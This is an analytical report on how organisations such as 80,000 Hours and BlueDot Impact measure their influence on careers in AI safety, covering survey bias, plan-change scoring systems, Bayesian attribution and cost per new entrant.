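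Asya's interviews also suggest that the first contact is often not the most important one. Hobbhahn's first contact was *Superintelligence*, but when Asya asked what had mattered most, he named people who already took AI safety seriously, personal grants, MATS and the funders who supported Apollo. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received Toby Ord's *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard, but mainly credited students there who kept encouraging him to apply for things. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker, found 80,000 Hours through an internet search and then read MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, but gave more weight to friends at Oxford and a fellowship in AI governance. First-touch attribution would credit all three careers to media, although the three people themselves gave most of the credit to other people and programmes. Media may still have led them to those people. Kidd is a partial exception,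 because he ranked *The Precipice* second, behind his university group, and said that it had convinced him to work on AI.

The main weakness of interviews is that people describe what influenced them after they know how their careers turned out. Someone who became a safety researcher has a reason to remember a book about AI they read ten years ago, while someone who read it and became a dentist may have forgotten it. Rose is unsure whether to accept the view that people overestimate how much particular events shaped their lives, and that only the largest effects they report are likely to be real. Interviewers also choose whom to interview. Asya chose successful people, and works for a funder that had paid for many of the programmes they described.

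Asking people more detailed questions can reduce the credit an organisation receives. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the biggest successes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review and asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed, and it later changed how it evaluated such cases.

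### Who answers the surveys

In April 2019, 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter sign-up appeal from its homepage, which cut new subscriptions by about 40% for around eight months. It later realised this might also have damaged its evaluation data. People who change their plans because of its work are much more likely to fill in its impact survey if they subscribe to the newsletter, and survey appeals on the podcast bring in far fewer responses. As a result, 80,000 Hours hears about some kinds of plan change more often than others.

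The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 newsletter readers and 100 people who only listen to the podcast change career because of what they read or heard. If 40 of the readers and 10 of the listeners answer the survey, the newsletter will appear four times as effective as the podcast, although they had the same effect. By the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours had tracked 604 plan changes and estimated that the true number was closer to 2,000. The newsletter finding suggests that the missing changes don't resemble the tracked ones, in which case 80,000 Hours can't correct for them by simply scaling up the totals for each source.

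80,000 Hours opened its 2022 user survey to anyone who had ever interacted with the organisation. The survey took about 20 minutes and every question was optional, so keen users were probably more likely to finish it. 80,000 Hours promoted it three times in its newsletter and twice on its podcast. Staff also emailed everyone who had received advice, people they had recorded as success stories and some applicants they had turned down, and team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had helped. The percentages can't describe the whole audience, because 80,000 Hours made a special effort to reach the people it had influenced most, though including rejected applicants helps a little with balance. The method is still a sensible way to collect success stories.

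The 2024 EA Survey had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since 18.5% of its respondents came to it through 80,000 Hours. When the analysts left those people out, the share who considered 80,000 Hours important for getting involved fell from 59% to 53%, and the share who had first heard of effective altruism there fell from 16% to about 12%. The first figure therefore doesn't depend mainly on who promoted the survey. The true value could be higher than 53%, because leaving those respondents out also removes people 80,000 Hours did influence.

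Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey may have a larger bias in favour of programmes that Coefficient Giving funds. The organisation found respondents partly through groups that bring people into the field, and Asya warns that respondents may have had its grantees in mind because it was running the survey. Her team tries to correct for this when using the data.

### From workers back to audiences

Suppose a survey with honest answers and no missing people found that 40% of AI safety workers had watched a particular channel before entering the field. That still wouldn't show what share of the channel's viewers become AI safety workers. Bayes' rule connects the two:

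P(job | saw) = P(saw | job) × P(job) ÷ P(saw)

P(job | saw) is the share of viewers who work in AI safety, and P(saw | job) is the share of AI safety workers who saw the channel. P(job) is the share of the whole population that works in AI safety, and P(saw) is the share that saw the channel.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 technically trained graduates work in AI safety, and the channel reached 40% of those workers and 10% of the other 99,000 graduates. It reached 10,300 people (400 + 9,900), and about 3.9% of them work in AI safety. If there were 1,000,000 graduates, with the same 1,000 workers and the same viewing rates, the channel would have reached 100,300 people, and only about 0.4% of them would work in AI safety. In both cases, a survey of the workers would find that 40% had watched the channel.

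A survey that included both workers and similar people outside the field could go further. The odds that a worker saw the channel are 40 to 60, and the odds for a non-worker are 10 to 90. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 6:

(0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 6

The odds ratio is the same for both population sizes and in both directions, so the odds of working in AI safety are also six times as high for viewers as for non-viewers. This association is strong and much more informative than the 40% alone, but it could arise even if the channel had no effect on anyone's career.

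For example, suppose that among the 100,000 graduates, 800 of the 1,000 workers and 19,800 of the 99,000 others were already interested in AI risk before the channel existed. Half of the interested people in each group watched the channel, and nobody else did. This produces the viewing rates above, 40% and 10%. Yet among the interested graduates, 400 of the 10,300 viewers work in AI safety, and so do 400 of the 10,300 non-viewers. Watching the channel made no difference, and the odds ratio of 6 comes entirely from the earlier interest. People who watch only after they start working in AI safety can also raise the odds ratio if the survey doesn't ask about dates, because their work gives them an obvious reason to watch videos about it.

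Most published surveys of the field lack even a comparison with people who don't work in it. Rose describes the 2020 results as mainly data about success stories, with very little on people who started towards this kind of work and turned away. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* still uses Coefficient Giving's survey to argue that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without active efforts to build the field. It cites the finding that over 60% of respondents named a specific fieldbuilding project among the most important factors in how they chose their path. The claim may well be true, and people's views about their own careers are some evidence for it, but the figure would also be high if most of these people had already been heading for AI safety and had joined whatever groups and courses existed.

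### Paid marketing at 80,000 Hours

Choosing between advertising channels is easier, because an organisation only needs to know which one brings in better people for the money. Even this requires following people past the first click. Suppose social media advertisements bring in newsletter subscribers for $5 each and a podcast campaign brings them in for $20 each. If one in 1,000 subscribers from the advertisements turns out to be a strong candidate for AI safety work, compared with one in 100 from the podcast, the cost per strong candidate is $5,000 for the advertisements and $2,000 for the podcast.

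80,000 Hours seems to have found something similar in the 2025 analysis that led it to cut its marketing budget. Its $4.8 million of advertisements and sponsorships had generally met or beaten expectations, but the analysis suggested that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as 80,000 Hours wanted. It moved effort into content that people find or share without advertising, starting with video, and kept offering free books, which the findings did not affect.

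This is a rare published case in which data about where people came from changed a large budget. However, 80,000 Hours gave only the conclusion, not how it defined a promising user or what each one cost. Some likely errors would make the advertisements look less effective than they were. 80,000 Hours estimates that people change their plans one to four years after their main engagement with its services, so many who arrived through advertisements in 2024 would not yet have done so by mid-2025. Viewers who saw a sponsorship and searched for the organisation later may also have gone uncounted. Another error would make the advertisements look more effective, because the campaigns added many people to the newsletter, and newsletter readers are the most likely to report a plan change.

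Some evidence suggests that the advertising did bring people to the website. In 2023, 80,000 Hours observed that changes in its marketing spending seemed to be the biggest predictor of changes in time spent on the site over the previous couple of years. This fits with the analysis, since advertisements can attract many visitors who would not otherwise have come, even if few of them are likely to take up AI safety work.

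## How 80,000 Hours has counted career plan changes

A plan change is a change in someone's intended or actual career path that they, or an evaluator, credit to an organisation. 80,000 Hours began collecting them in 2013. Its running total was 107 at the end of that year, 453 at the end of 2015, about 2,100 at the end of 2018 and 604 at the end of 2022. The total fell because 80,000 Hours changed what it counted. It has done this several times, usually after finding that the existing measure was hard to apply or gave it too much credit.

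### Changes of intention

80,000 Hours first defined a "significant plan change" using probabilities. According to its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, people had to say that their chance of pursuing some mission, cause or next step had moved by at least 20%, they had to attribute this to 80,000 Hours, and there had to be a plausible story about how it had happened. For example, someone might put their chances at 55% for medical school and 45% for law school, then read an article on the website and change them to 75% and 25%. That is just enough to count, although medicine was their favourite both before and after. If people said they had a new favourite, staff assumed that the shift was bigger than 20%.

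Of the 107 cases, 58 came from a survey, 20 from an evaluation of the coaching service and 19 from a blog post, and staff already knew about the other 10. Staff wrote up ten randomly chosen cases and asked the people involved to correct any mistakes. 80,000 Hours still thought it was more likely to be overstating its influence than understating it. About a quarter of the 107 people knew the team personally, and people may not realise how much other effective altruism groups would have changed their plans anyway.

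Few of these changes had much to do with AI. Staff listed what had changed for 20 of the people, chosen at random. Twelve had become more likely to "earn to give", or take a well-paid job in order to donate. Only three had become more likely to work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI.

80,000 Hours also used the definition to estimate how much work it had redirected. It multiplied 107 people by 20% and by four years, its estimate of the time between major career decisions, and got about 85 years of labour. This calculation is reasonable only if people's stated probabilities are accurate, so that if a hundred people each report a 20-point rise, about twenty more of them take that path. 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change*, from 2015, gives the difficulty of measuring a 20% shift as one reason for dropping the old definition.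 The old wording also covered people who went from 80% to 100% sure of an existing plan, though staff had never counted them.

Under the 2015 definition, a person counts only if they tell 80,000 Hours that it changed the career they intend to follow, and they believe the change will increase the good they do over their lifetime. Moving from academia to politics counts, as does moving from maths to economics within academia, or keeping the same job but giving away an extra 10% of income. Feeling more confident about an existing plan doesn't count. Neither does a new opinion about which problem is most pressing, such as becoming convinced that it is AI, if the person's job and donations stay the same.

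Staff could apply this definition every month using survey answers. Every year or two, they separately evaluated the harder question of how many changes would have happened anyway. The monthly figure therefore depended on people's beliefs about what had caused their decisions. It also counted intentions, so someone who planned to move into AI safety but never did would stay in the total until staff found out.

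80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* reports 453 changes by the end of 2015, of which 353 were new that year. The table shows only 26 changes up to the end of 2013, although the earlier analysis had found 107 in the same period. 80,000 Hours explains that it moves people to a later year when they make a second, more valuable change, and removes cases that new information disconfirms. It offers this explanation for a slight difference from the previous year's report, but the count up to the end of 2013 fell by about three-quarters. Moving people to later years also makes the annual growth look steeper than it was.

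### Points for bigger changes

The count gave switching degree course the same weight as founding a charity. In October 2015, 80,000 Hours began scoring each change 0.1, 1 or 10 for the extra good it expected to result, and called the total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes", or IASPCs. A change typically scored 10 if someone had moved to a highly effective organisation largely because of 80,000 Hours, or had become a donor of more than $100,000 a year. It typically scored 1 if they had pledged a tenth of their income to charity or switched into research on a pressing problem, and 0.1 if they had taken a step that might be useful later but was less obviously focused on pressing problems.

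The 453 changes totalled 600.6 points. Between 2014 and 2015, the number of new changes rose almost fivefold while their points slightly more than doubled, so the average change fell from about 2 points to 0.9. The unweighted count could not show that most of the growth came from small changes.

By December 2016, 80,000 Hours (2016) had recorded just over 1,500 points. That month it asked donors for at least £1.7 million, aiming to triple the monthly rate in 2017. One reader objected that the organisation counted it as a success both when someone left a high-paying job for direct work and when someone else moved in the opposite direction. Both can be improvements only if each person is moving to what they do best, which is much harder to show. 80,000 Hours replied that most of the people came from ordinary careers, and that a switch between two good options would get a lower score or none.

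The same discussion includes one of the few early figures specific to AI. In 2015 and 2016, 80,000 Hours found 46 people with a relevant quantitative background who were concerned about existential risk and had switched towards AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours. Percentages elsewhere in the appeal imply about 1,400 plan changes in 2016 alone, so an AI safety funder who relied on the overall total would have been counting mostly other kinds of plan change.

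80,000 Hours says that halfway through 2017 it dropped its target of tripling the rate. It had also wanted to focus on the most valuable changes, but the points undervalued them. Those changes also took one to three years to appear, and the projects it had planned were better suited to producing small ones. A team trying to meet the target would have done best by persuading as many people as possible to make modest changes. 80,000 Hours responded by adding ratings of 100 and 1,000.

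The numbers in the table come from 80,000 Hours' review of 2018 (80,000 Hours, 2019), and the typical cases come from the review's appendix on scoring (80,000 Hours, 2019).

| Rating | Typical case | Changes by end of 2018 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes a giving pledge, or has about a 10% chance of making a 10-point change | 1,986 | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starts graduate school aiming at AI safety | 133 | 1,330 |
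| 100 | Becomes an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | Does something about ten times as valuable as a 100-point change | 1 | 1,000 |

80,000 Hours put the total at about 6,000 points, after small deductions for downgrades and for five negative ratings, which went to people whose careers it had made worse or who had done harm. Nearly half of the total came from 21 people, or 1% of the changes, and less than a third came from the 1,986 smallest changes. 80,000 Hours thought the points understated this difference, because it considered a 100-point change to be worth more than 100 times as much as a 1-point change.

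One person can make a total like this rise or fall. 80,000 Hours recorded fewer new points in 2018 than in 2017, but without a single 1,000-point change in 2017, the number would have grown by 31%. New 10-point changes also fell, from 50 to 38, but 80,000 Hours later decided that staff had applied stricter standards and that the 2018 figure was about 20% too low, which accounts for most of the fall.

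Scores for past years changed as well. The points for 2013 to 2015 totaled 600.6 in the original update but about 1,000 in the 2018 review. The new 100-point category probably explains much of the increase, since five of the changes in those years now had that rating. Staff also revised ratings as they learned how people's careers had gone.

Some of the cases are very relevant to AI safety media because they began with something 80,000 Hours published. Zac Kenton was doing a PhD in theoretical physics when he came across the 80,000 Hours career guide in 2016. He decided to switch to AI safety, had an advising session that put him in touch with researchers, and became a machine learning postdoc at Oxford. Carina Prunkl had planned an academic career in the philosophy of physics. Reading 80,000 Hours' research made her aware of AI governance and led her to apply for advising, which pointed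 her to the Oxford research programme she later joined.

In both cases, a conversation followed the reading. 80,000 Hours found that people typically read its material for several years before making a highly rated change, and that almost none of the most valuable changes happened without some in-person contact with its staff or the wider effective altruism community. This makes it difficult to say how many such changes a website or podcast would produce by itself, though Kenton and Prunkl might never have applied for advising without the reading.

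### Cotra's interviews

80,000 Hours had tried to remove changes that would have happened anyway. For each of the most valuable changes, staff spoke to the person and wrote a case study. They then reduced the change's estimated value to allow for the chance that 80,000 Hours had made no difference or that the person would have found an equally good role later. The reduction could range from less than 20% to more than 80%.

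Ajeya Cotra later interviewed some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review, asking more detailed questions. Their answers suggested that these reductions had been too small, and she estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. The organisation calls this the most important mistake it found in 2019.

More questions could produce a different answer. For example, someone who works in AI policy might say that they probably wouldn't be there without an advising call. When an interviewer asks who else they were talking to that year, they might mention two friends who already worked in the field, one of whom sent them the job advertisement. Their first answer was honest, but they were thinking about the call because the question was about it. 80,000 Hours similarly concluded that it had been too optimistic about how easily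 it could change the long-term direction of someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism, because that community often helps people change careers in other ways.

When 80,000 Hours reviewed its earlier claims, five changes once rated 100 or more failed its new standard. If all five were among the 21 in the table, it had to withdraw about a quarter of its best cases. But removing five 100-point changes takes only 500 points from a total of about 6,000, and the loss is still less than a quarter if one of the five was the 1,000-point change. If the points are a fair guide, most of a twofold overstatement must have come from 80,000 Hours claiming too much credit for changes it had partly caused.

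Whether a factor of two matters depends on how far the benefits exceeded the costs. 80,000 Hours had estimated that a typical 100-point change took 0.45 years of staff time and added at least a year of work on a top problem by someone about as effective as its own staff. Halving the benefit leaves about half a year gained for 0.45 years of staff time plus the money spent, so on this comparison the programme goes from clearly worthwhile to roughly breaking even. The donors and researchers 80,000 Hours consulted usually valued such a change at $1 million to $3 million, and half of that is still many times the cost. However, 80,000 Hours acknowledged significant reasons why this method could overstate its impact.

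The check also had limits. Cotra spoke to only some of the people, chosen from the top of the list. Unusually high estimates are more likely to contain large errors in the organisation's favour, so the 1-point changes may have been less exaggerated, or exaggerated in a different way. Even detailed questions can't establish what a person would have done otherwise.

80,000 Hours found several other faults when it reviewed the system:

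- When it had helped someone enter a field sooner, it had not properly allowed for the skills and reputation they would have gained in the meantime.
- It had confused itself about opportunity costs, in a way that probably made its work look more cost-effective than it was.
- Its case studies were often unclear and sounded more optimistic than it intended.
- Staff had applied the ratings inconsistently and had not investigated the top cases thoroughly enough.
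- It had put a lot of effort into the points system, although many donors did not find it useful and it often did little to help the organisation set its own priorities.

The last item seems the most damaging. Staff can improve interviews and scoring rules, but they have little reason to maintain an expensive measure that affects few decisions.

### The measures since 2019

80,000 Hours spent about one full-time staff year designing two replacements. 80,000 Hours (2020) held back its review of 2019 until it had heard from some of its largest donors. The review included seven pages of updates on the organization's past impact.

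One system covers *top plan changes*, the few cases that account for most of the expected value. Staff investigate each case in depth, using a template with questions about what else influenced the person and what would have happened otherwise. They now require evidence beyond a person's own statement that 80,000 Hours changed the direction of their career. Staff also use these case studies to produce a figure in *discounted impact-adjusted peak years* (DIPYs), which are years of work at a person's peak productivity, adjusted for impact and discounted when they lie further in the future.

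The other system counts *criteria-based plan changes*. Staff check survey answers against fixed conditions, which is quicker than writing case studies and should make different staff members more likely to reach the same result. Under the criteria 80,000 Hours used in 2022, a change counted only if the person had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without its programmes.

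The example of Maya, an invented physics student, shows how much the choice of measure matters. She puts a 70% chance on a career in finance and 10% on AI safety. After a year of listening to the 80,000 Hours podcast and one advising call, she raises AI safety to 60% and starts a master's degree in machine learning to work on it. She credits 80,000 Hours with the change, but thinks there is a 60% chance she would have started the degree anyway.

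| Measure | What matters in Maya's case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shift | AI safety rose by 50 points and she credits 80,000 Hours | 1 change |
| 2015 definition | She says it changed her intended path for the better | 1 change |
| IASPC, 2015 scale | She switched into research on a pressing problem | 1 point |
| IASPC, 2018 scale | She started graduate school aiming at AI safety | 10 points |
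| DIPYs | Her expected future work, after discounts | 0.5, on the assumptions below |
| Top plan change | She is still a student with an uncertain future in the field | Probably 0 for now |
| Criteria-based | She started a different course, and 40% is above the threshold | 1 change |

The DIPY score needs the most assumptions. Suppose evaluators think Maya has a 25% chance of becoming a safety researcher and would then contribute the equivalent of ten years at her peak. They accept her 40% and halve the result because the work is years away. In simplified form, her score is 10 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.5. An evaluator who put her chance at 50% would get double the score from the same interview.

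Suppose that under closer questioning Maya remembers that her tutor had already suggested the course, and lowers her estimate from 40% to 20%. Her DIPY score halves, and she no longer counts as a criteria-based change. She would still count under both early definitions, because she still says that 80,000 Hours changed her plans, and neither definition depends on how likely the change was without 80,000 Hours.

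80,000 Hours reported in its 2020 review that it had added 12 top plan changes and removed one after re-evaluating it. It also recorded 188 criteria-based changes. The removal is a good sign, because the organisation had previously accepted too many reported successes.

In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours judged that it had caused fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. Its leading explanation was that its audience had grown very quickly between 2015 and 2017, bringing in people who were ready to change careers and had not heard its arguments before. Once those people had changed careers, further growth was harder. 80,000 Hours was unsure about this explanation, but if it is right, the conversion rate of a new audience will overestimate what the same channel can achieve a few years later.

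### What the 266 changes of 2022 imply

In the 2022 user survey, the last with detailed results, 1,021 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff identified 266 of them (26%) as having made a criteria-based plan change. The other 755 either had not taken a different job or course or had not reached the 30% threshold.

The 30% threshold is low in the sense that it includes people who think they would probably have made the same move anyway. Someone at exactly 30% believes there is a 70% chance of that, but they add one to the count, the same as someone who is certain they would not have moved. 80,000 Hours may therefore have changed the careers of all 266 people, but the actual number is probably smaller.

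The threshold does allow a minimum estimate. If each person's stated chance is correct, adding up the chances gives the expected number of moves that would not have happened otherwise:

266 × 0.30 ≈ 80

This holds even if the cases are connected, for example because two friends persuaded each other. The true expected number would be higher than 80, because many people will have given chances above 30%. If the average was 50%, it would be 133. People below the threshold would add some more. For example, 100 others who had changed jobs and each put the chance at 10% would add ten expected moves but none to the count of 266.

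The minimum of 80 depends on people's stated chances, and Cotra found that answers of this kind were too generous. If people overstated their chances by a factor of two, the minimum falls to about 40. A cut-off also tends to select overestimates. If two people each have a true chance of 25%, the total includes the one who guesses 35% but not the one who guesses 15%. Cotra's factor of two came from different people and an older system, so we can't assume it applies here, but 80 is a safe minimum only if the survey answers can be trusted.

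The 266 changes also don't give a minimum for AI safety, because they cover all the problems that 80,000 Hours works on. They vary greatly in value. Staff judged 19 to be among the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and 69 to be moderately impressive, leaving 178 in neither group. Without each person's stated chances and chosen field, nobody can convert these figures into a number of additional AI safety workers.

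The results are more informative about which media had mattered. Respondents with criteria-based changes most often named the website as the most important influence. Among those who had found 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022, more than a quarter mentioned its 2017 career guide, although the organisation had stopped prioritising the guide in April 2019. People with more impressive changes were also more likely to mention the guide. 80,000 Hours was considering an updated version at the time and says it published a second edition in 2023. The survey may have influenced that decision, whereas the points system had often failed to influence decisions.

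### Whether to rely on one number

When 80,000 Hours published its review of 2021 and 2022, a reader asked why actual changes in behaviour were not more prominent in it. The summary led with growth in listening time, job board clicks and advising calls, and gave no number of plan changes. The reader also asked whether criteria-based changes were now the main measure, and whether 80,000 Hours had met its predictions for them. 80,000 Hours had made no such predictions for 2021.

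The staff member who had until recently been responsible for impact evaluation replied. It would be natural, this person wrote, to treat the organisation as a funnel that ends in one number, which staff could use as a company uses revenue. But no measure had been strong enough. DIPYs came closest, and they had serious problems:

- They arrived years after the work that produced them.
- They took hundreds of hours to put together.
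- They required many judgement calls. Different raters often disagreed, and so did the same rater at different times.
- Most came from interviews by 80,000 Hours staff, and people may exaggerate how much an organisation helped them when its own staff ask (social-desirability bias).
- 80,000 Hours couldn't publish the case studies, so outsiders couldn't check them.
- They captured only a small part of its impact and left out side effects on other people.

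Instead, the former evaluation lead considered several kinds of evidence together: Open Philanthropy's survey, the EA Survey, the organisation's user survey, its case studies, data on how people used its services, and people's impressions of the quality of its work.

The best argument for this approach is that the sources have different faults. Staff at 80,000 Hours can influence an interviewee but not the number of clicks on the job board. Open Philanthropy chose respondents who seemed especially promising, while the EA Survey is open to a much wider group. If the podcast does well in all of them, no single bias is likely to explain the result. The experience of 80,000 Hours in 2017 also supports this approach. It had set a target for one metric, then found that pursuing the target favoured the wrong projects.

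All three surveys rely on people's memories of what influenced them and mostly reach people who are still involved, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The clicks avoid these problems but don't show whether anyone changed career. Most of the sources can show that 80,000 Hours matters to people in the field, but only the case studies and the user survey address how many would have made the same move without it.

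Combining sources also relies heavily on the organisation's judgement, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether its work is getting better or worse. In late 2023 a reader pointed out that staff numbers had risen by about 35% that year while only one of the main published measures had changed much. 80,000 Hours replied that those measures didn't capture all of its impact and that growing the team would still increase that impact significantly. When another reader asked for evidence, it said it couldn't share much of its impact data because the data contained personal details or came from other people's analyses. Those are good reasons for confidentiality, but they mean donors have to rely mostly on trust.

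The former evaluation lead's argument against managing an organisation by one number is strong, but the argument against regularly publishing such a number is much weaker. 80,000 Hours could ask the same criteria-based questions every two years and report the results by problem area, with the average stated chance, without anyone having to publish a private case study. If people exaggerate, the figures would still be too high, but the trend would be informative if similar people answered each time and exaggerated by about the same amount.

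### What 80,000 Hours publishes now

The latest total is still the 604 plan changes up to the end of 2022 that 80,000 Hours reports on its donation page. The page defines a plan change as a major decision to pursue a higher-impact path, such as taking a job or going to graduate school, that the person says they might not have made without the organisation. This definition is narrower than the one behind the 2018 total, which included people who had only taken a giving pledge. The 604 should still be higher than the number of people who would not have changed plans without 80,000 Hours, because it includes people who say only that they might not have.

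The review of 2023 to mid-2025 doesn't update this figure. It reports engagement hours, advising calls, clicks, known job placements and the organisation's results in the EA Survey. For plan changes, it lists only individual stories added to the 80,000 Hours website, including those of the AI safety researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda and of Katie Hearsum, who chairs the board of the 80,000 Hours Foundation. 80,000 Hours explains that it was not raising money at the time and had initially considered not publishing an external review that year. It also warns that the review is more positive than a full one would have been, partly because difficulties are harder to write about briefly.

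The cost per engagement hour rose from $14.9 in 2022 to about $18 in 2024, as a reader calculated in a comment on the announcement by 80,000 Hours (2025). Nobody outside the organisation can calculate the cost per plan change from the figures in that review, so outsiders can't tell whether the organisation became less efficient or the extra money attracted people who were more likely to change career, in which case the higher cost per hour could be an improvement.

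The first of the shorter six-monthly updates, published in 2026, has one plan-change story and no count either. More of it covers job placements. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about candidates from its job board. Employers can confirm that they hired someone, so placements are easier to check than survey answers about influence. But people who find jobs through the board were already looking for such work, so their placements are little evidence of which article or video first interested them.

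80,000 Hours may be measuring more than it publishes. By mid-2025 it had hired a strategic analysis lead, Victoria Brook, to help understand the impact of its programmes. This work will be especially useful for video, because AI in Context started two and a half years after the period covered by the last published count. With the usual lag of one to four years, most plan changes by its first viewers should happen between mid-2026 and mid-2029.

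## BlueDot Impact: from course application to work on AI safety

Course providers know far more about their students than people who run websites or YouTube channels know about their audiences. BlueDot Impact asks applicants about their background and career plans before the course starts, so it can later compare those plans with what the applicants went on to do. 80,000 Hours mostly has to ask people afterwards what they would have done without it.

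### The path through a course

*Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) describes how BlueDot admitted people to its course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. An AI system scored each application against set criteria. Staff then read more than a thousand applications and made all the decisions themselves. Successful applicants confirmed their places by entering the times they were free, and BlueDot sorted them into small groups.

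Participants spent eight weeks on reading and discussion, then worked on a project. BlueDot's meeting software recorded who attended, and an automated check removed people who missed two sessions in a row. Because of a bug, it also removed some people who hadn't. To get a certificate, participants had to attend almost every session, or attend most of them and submit a project of at least moderate quality.

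The next alignment course began in June. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, compares the two:

| Share of participants who | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the first session | 93% | – |
| Attended session 8 | 71% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 15% | 28% |

The completion rate for March is therefore 71%, or 36% if graduates must submit a project. Jones treats all these measures as proxies for BlueDot's goal of getting more people to do useful work on important problems. Graduates often need further training before they can do that work, and even when they do well, it is hard to tell how much the course contributed.

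After the course, BlueDot acts partly as a recruiter. By 2024 it was sharing data about its students with Anthropic and other organisations that were hiring. According to its *Technical AI Safety* page, BlueDot now offers introductions to hiring managers and small project grants. It also offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs to move into the field. Someone who took a course in 2026 may therefore owe a new job as much to an introduction or a grant as to the teaching. Any estimate of the cost per job for recent courses should include a share of the $12.6 million that BlueDot has awarded in grants.

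### Where applicants heard about the course

BlueDot's application form asks people where they heard about the course, which provides rare data on how people move from media to training. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, sorted the answers into rough categories. About 60% of accepted participants came through a recommendation: 20% from the effective altruism community, 20% from unspecified referrals, 15% from the 80,000 Hours website or its advisers, and a combined 5% from Rob Miles, Rational Animations, MATS and two other organisations. Another 8% used a search engine.

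Two of the best-known YouTube channels about AI safety together accounted for at most 5% of participants. Their influence could be larger than this, because a long-time viewer who heard about the course from a friend would probably name the friend as the source.

BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants from LessWrong, 58% of those from 80,000 Hours and 15% of those from Rational Animations, so 100 applicants from Rational Animations produced about as many participants as 24 from LessWrong. Of the few participants from Rational Animations, 45% missed at most one session, compared with 30% overall, and 9% dropped out, compared with an average of 17%. Jones was happy to keep receiving applications from Rational Animations because BlueDot had made its review process more efficient.

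LinkedIn advertisements did worse. BlueDot accepted 14% of the people they brought in, a third of those dropped out, and none submitted a high-quality project, though the numbers were small. For the June course BlueDot tested several platforms, including Blind, a forum for employees of technology companies:

| Platform | Cost per click | Cost per application | Cost per accepted applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
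| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 |
| Blind | £0.58 | £804.89 | – |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | – |

One application took about 45 clicks from LinkedIn, about 680 from Twitter and roughly 9,000 from Reddit. Ranking these campaigns by cost per click would have put them in almost exactly the reverse of the right order. Ranking by views could easily produce the same error.

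Answers on a form can also be too vague to use. Many applicants wrote only "LinkedIn", which could mean an advertisement or a colleague's post. BlueDot Impact asked 125 of them to be more specific, and 51 replied. Of those, 26 had seen a post, 15 had seen an advertisement (including posts by BlueDot's own accounts), 6 had come some other way and 4 couldn't remember. BlueDot concluded that advertising accounted for at least 32% of these applications (15 of the 47 people who replied and remembered). The strict minimum is 12% (15 of 125), because nobody knows whether advertising brought in any of the 78 people who didn't reply or couldn't remember.

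All these figures are from 2024. BlueDot's website now asks visitors to accept cookies that link visits to applications, so it may have better data. But it doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of applicants by source for 2025 or 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many people applied after watching the first AI in Context video, which linked to BlueDot.

### The 2022 cohort

BlueDot's main evidence about careers comes from an alignment course that began in January 2022, seven months before BlueDot became an organisation. Its organisers received 450 applications, made 342 offers and spent roughly £440 per student. In May 2024, BlueDot compared the participants' work at the start of the course with their work about two years later.

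For the starting figure, staff read each person's CV or LinkedIn profile and their application answers about their experience and plans, and judged that 18 people were already working on AI safety. For the later figure, staff searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They found 123 people working on it more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

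BlueDot told donors that the share working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%. Of the 342 people, 18 were already in the field, so a better conversion rate is 105 out of the other 324, or 32%.

Both percentages count everyone who got an offer. BlueDot calls the 123 people graduates, but it didn't track attendance in 2022, so it doesn't know who finished. If people dropped out at the same rate as in March 2024, about 100 of the 342 had stopped coming by the eighth session. Including them was the cautious choice, since they were probably less likely to enter the field.

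The search could have missed people who say little about their work online, or included people whose work is only loosely connected to AI safety. BlueDot doesn't say how many people answered the survey or how many of the 123 it identified from a profile alone. In a later appeal to donors, it described all 123 as working in "impactful" roles, but the study had not assessed impact.

BlueDot then divided the 105 new entrants according to their original applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career because they had other plans or no career plans. After comparing their applications with their later work and survey answers, BlueDot concluded that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, so it probably redirected them. The other 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. In the survey, they described how the course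 had helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them, so BlueDot believes it accelerated their careers.

People stated their plans when they applied, so hindsight couldn't have changed their answers. But they wanted a place on an alignment course, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their interest in alignment careers. Some of the 85 may have been less committed than they sounded, and the course may have redirected a few of them. On the other hand, all 20 of the supposedly uninterested people had chosen to apply for a course on alignment, and those with no plans might have entered the field later.

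### What each new entrant cost

At £440 for each of 342 people, the course cost about £150,000. The cost per person depends on whom the course gets credit for:

| People credited to the course | Number | Cost each at £440 per student | Cost each at £1,200 per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new entrants | 105 | £1,430 | £3,910 |
| All 20 who had expressed no interest | 20 | £7,520 | £20,520 |
| A bare majority of those 20 | 11 | £13,680 | £37,310 |

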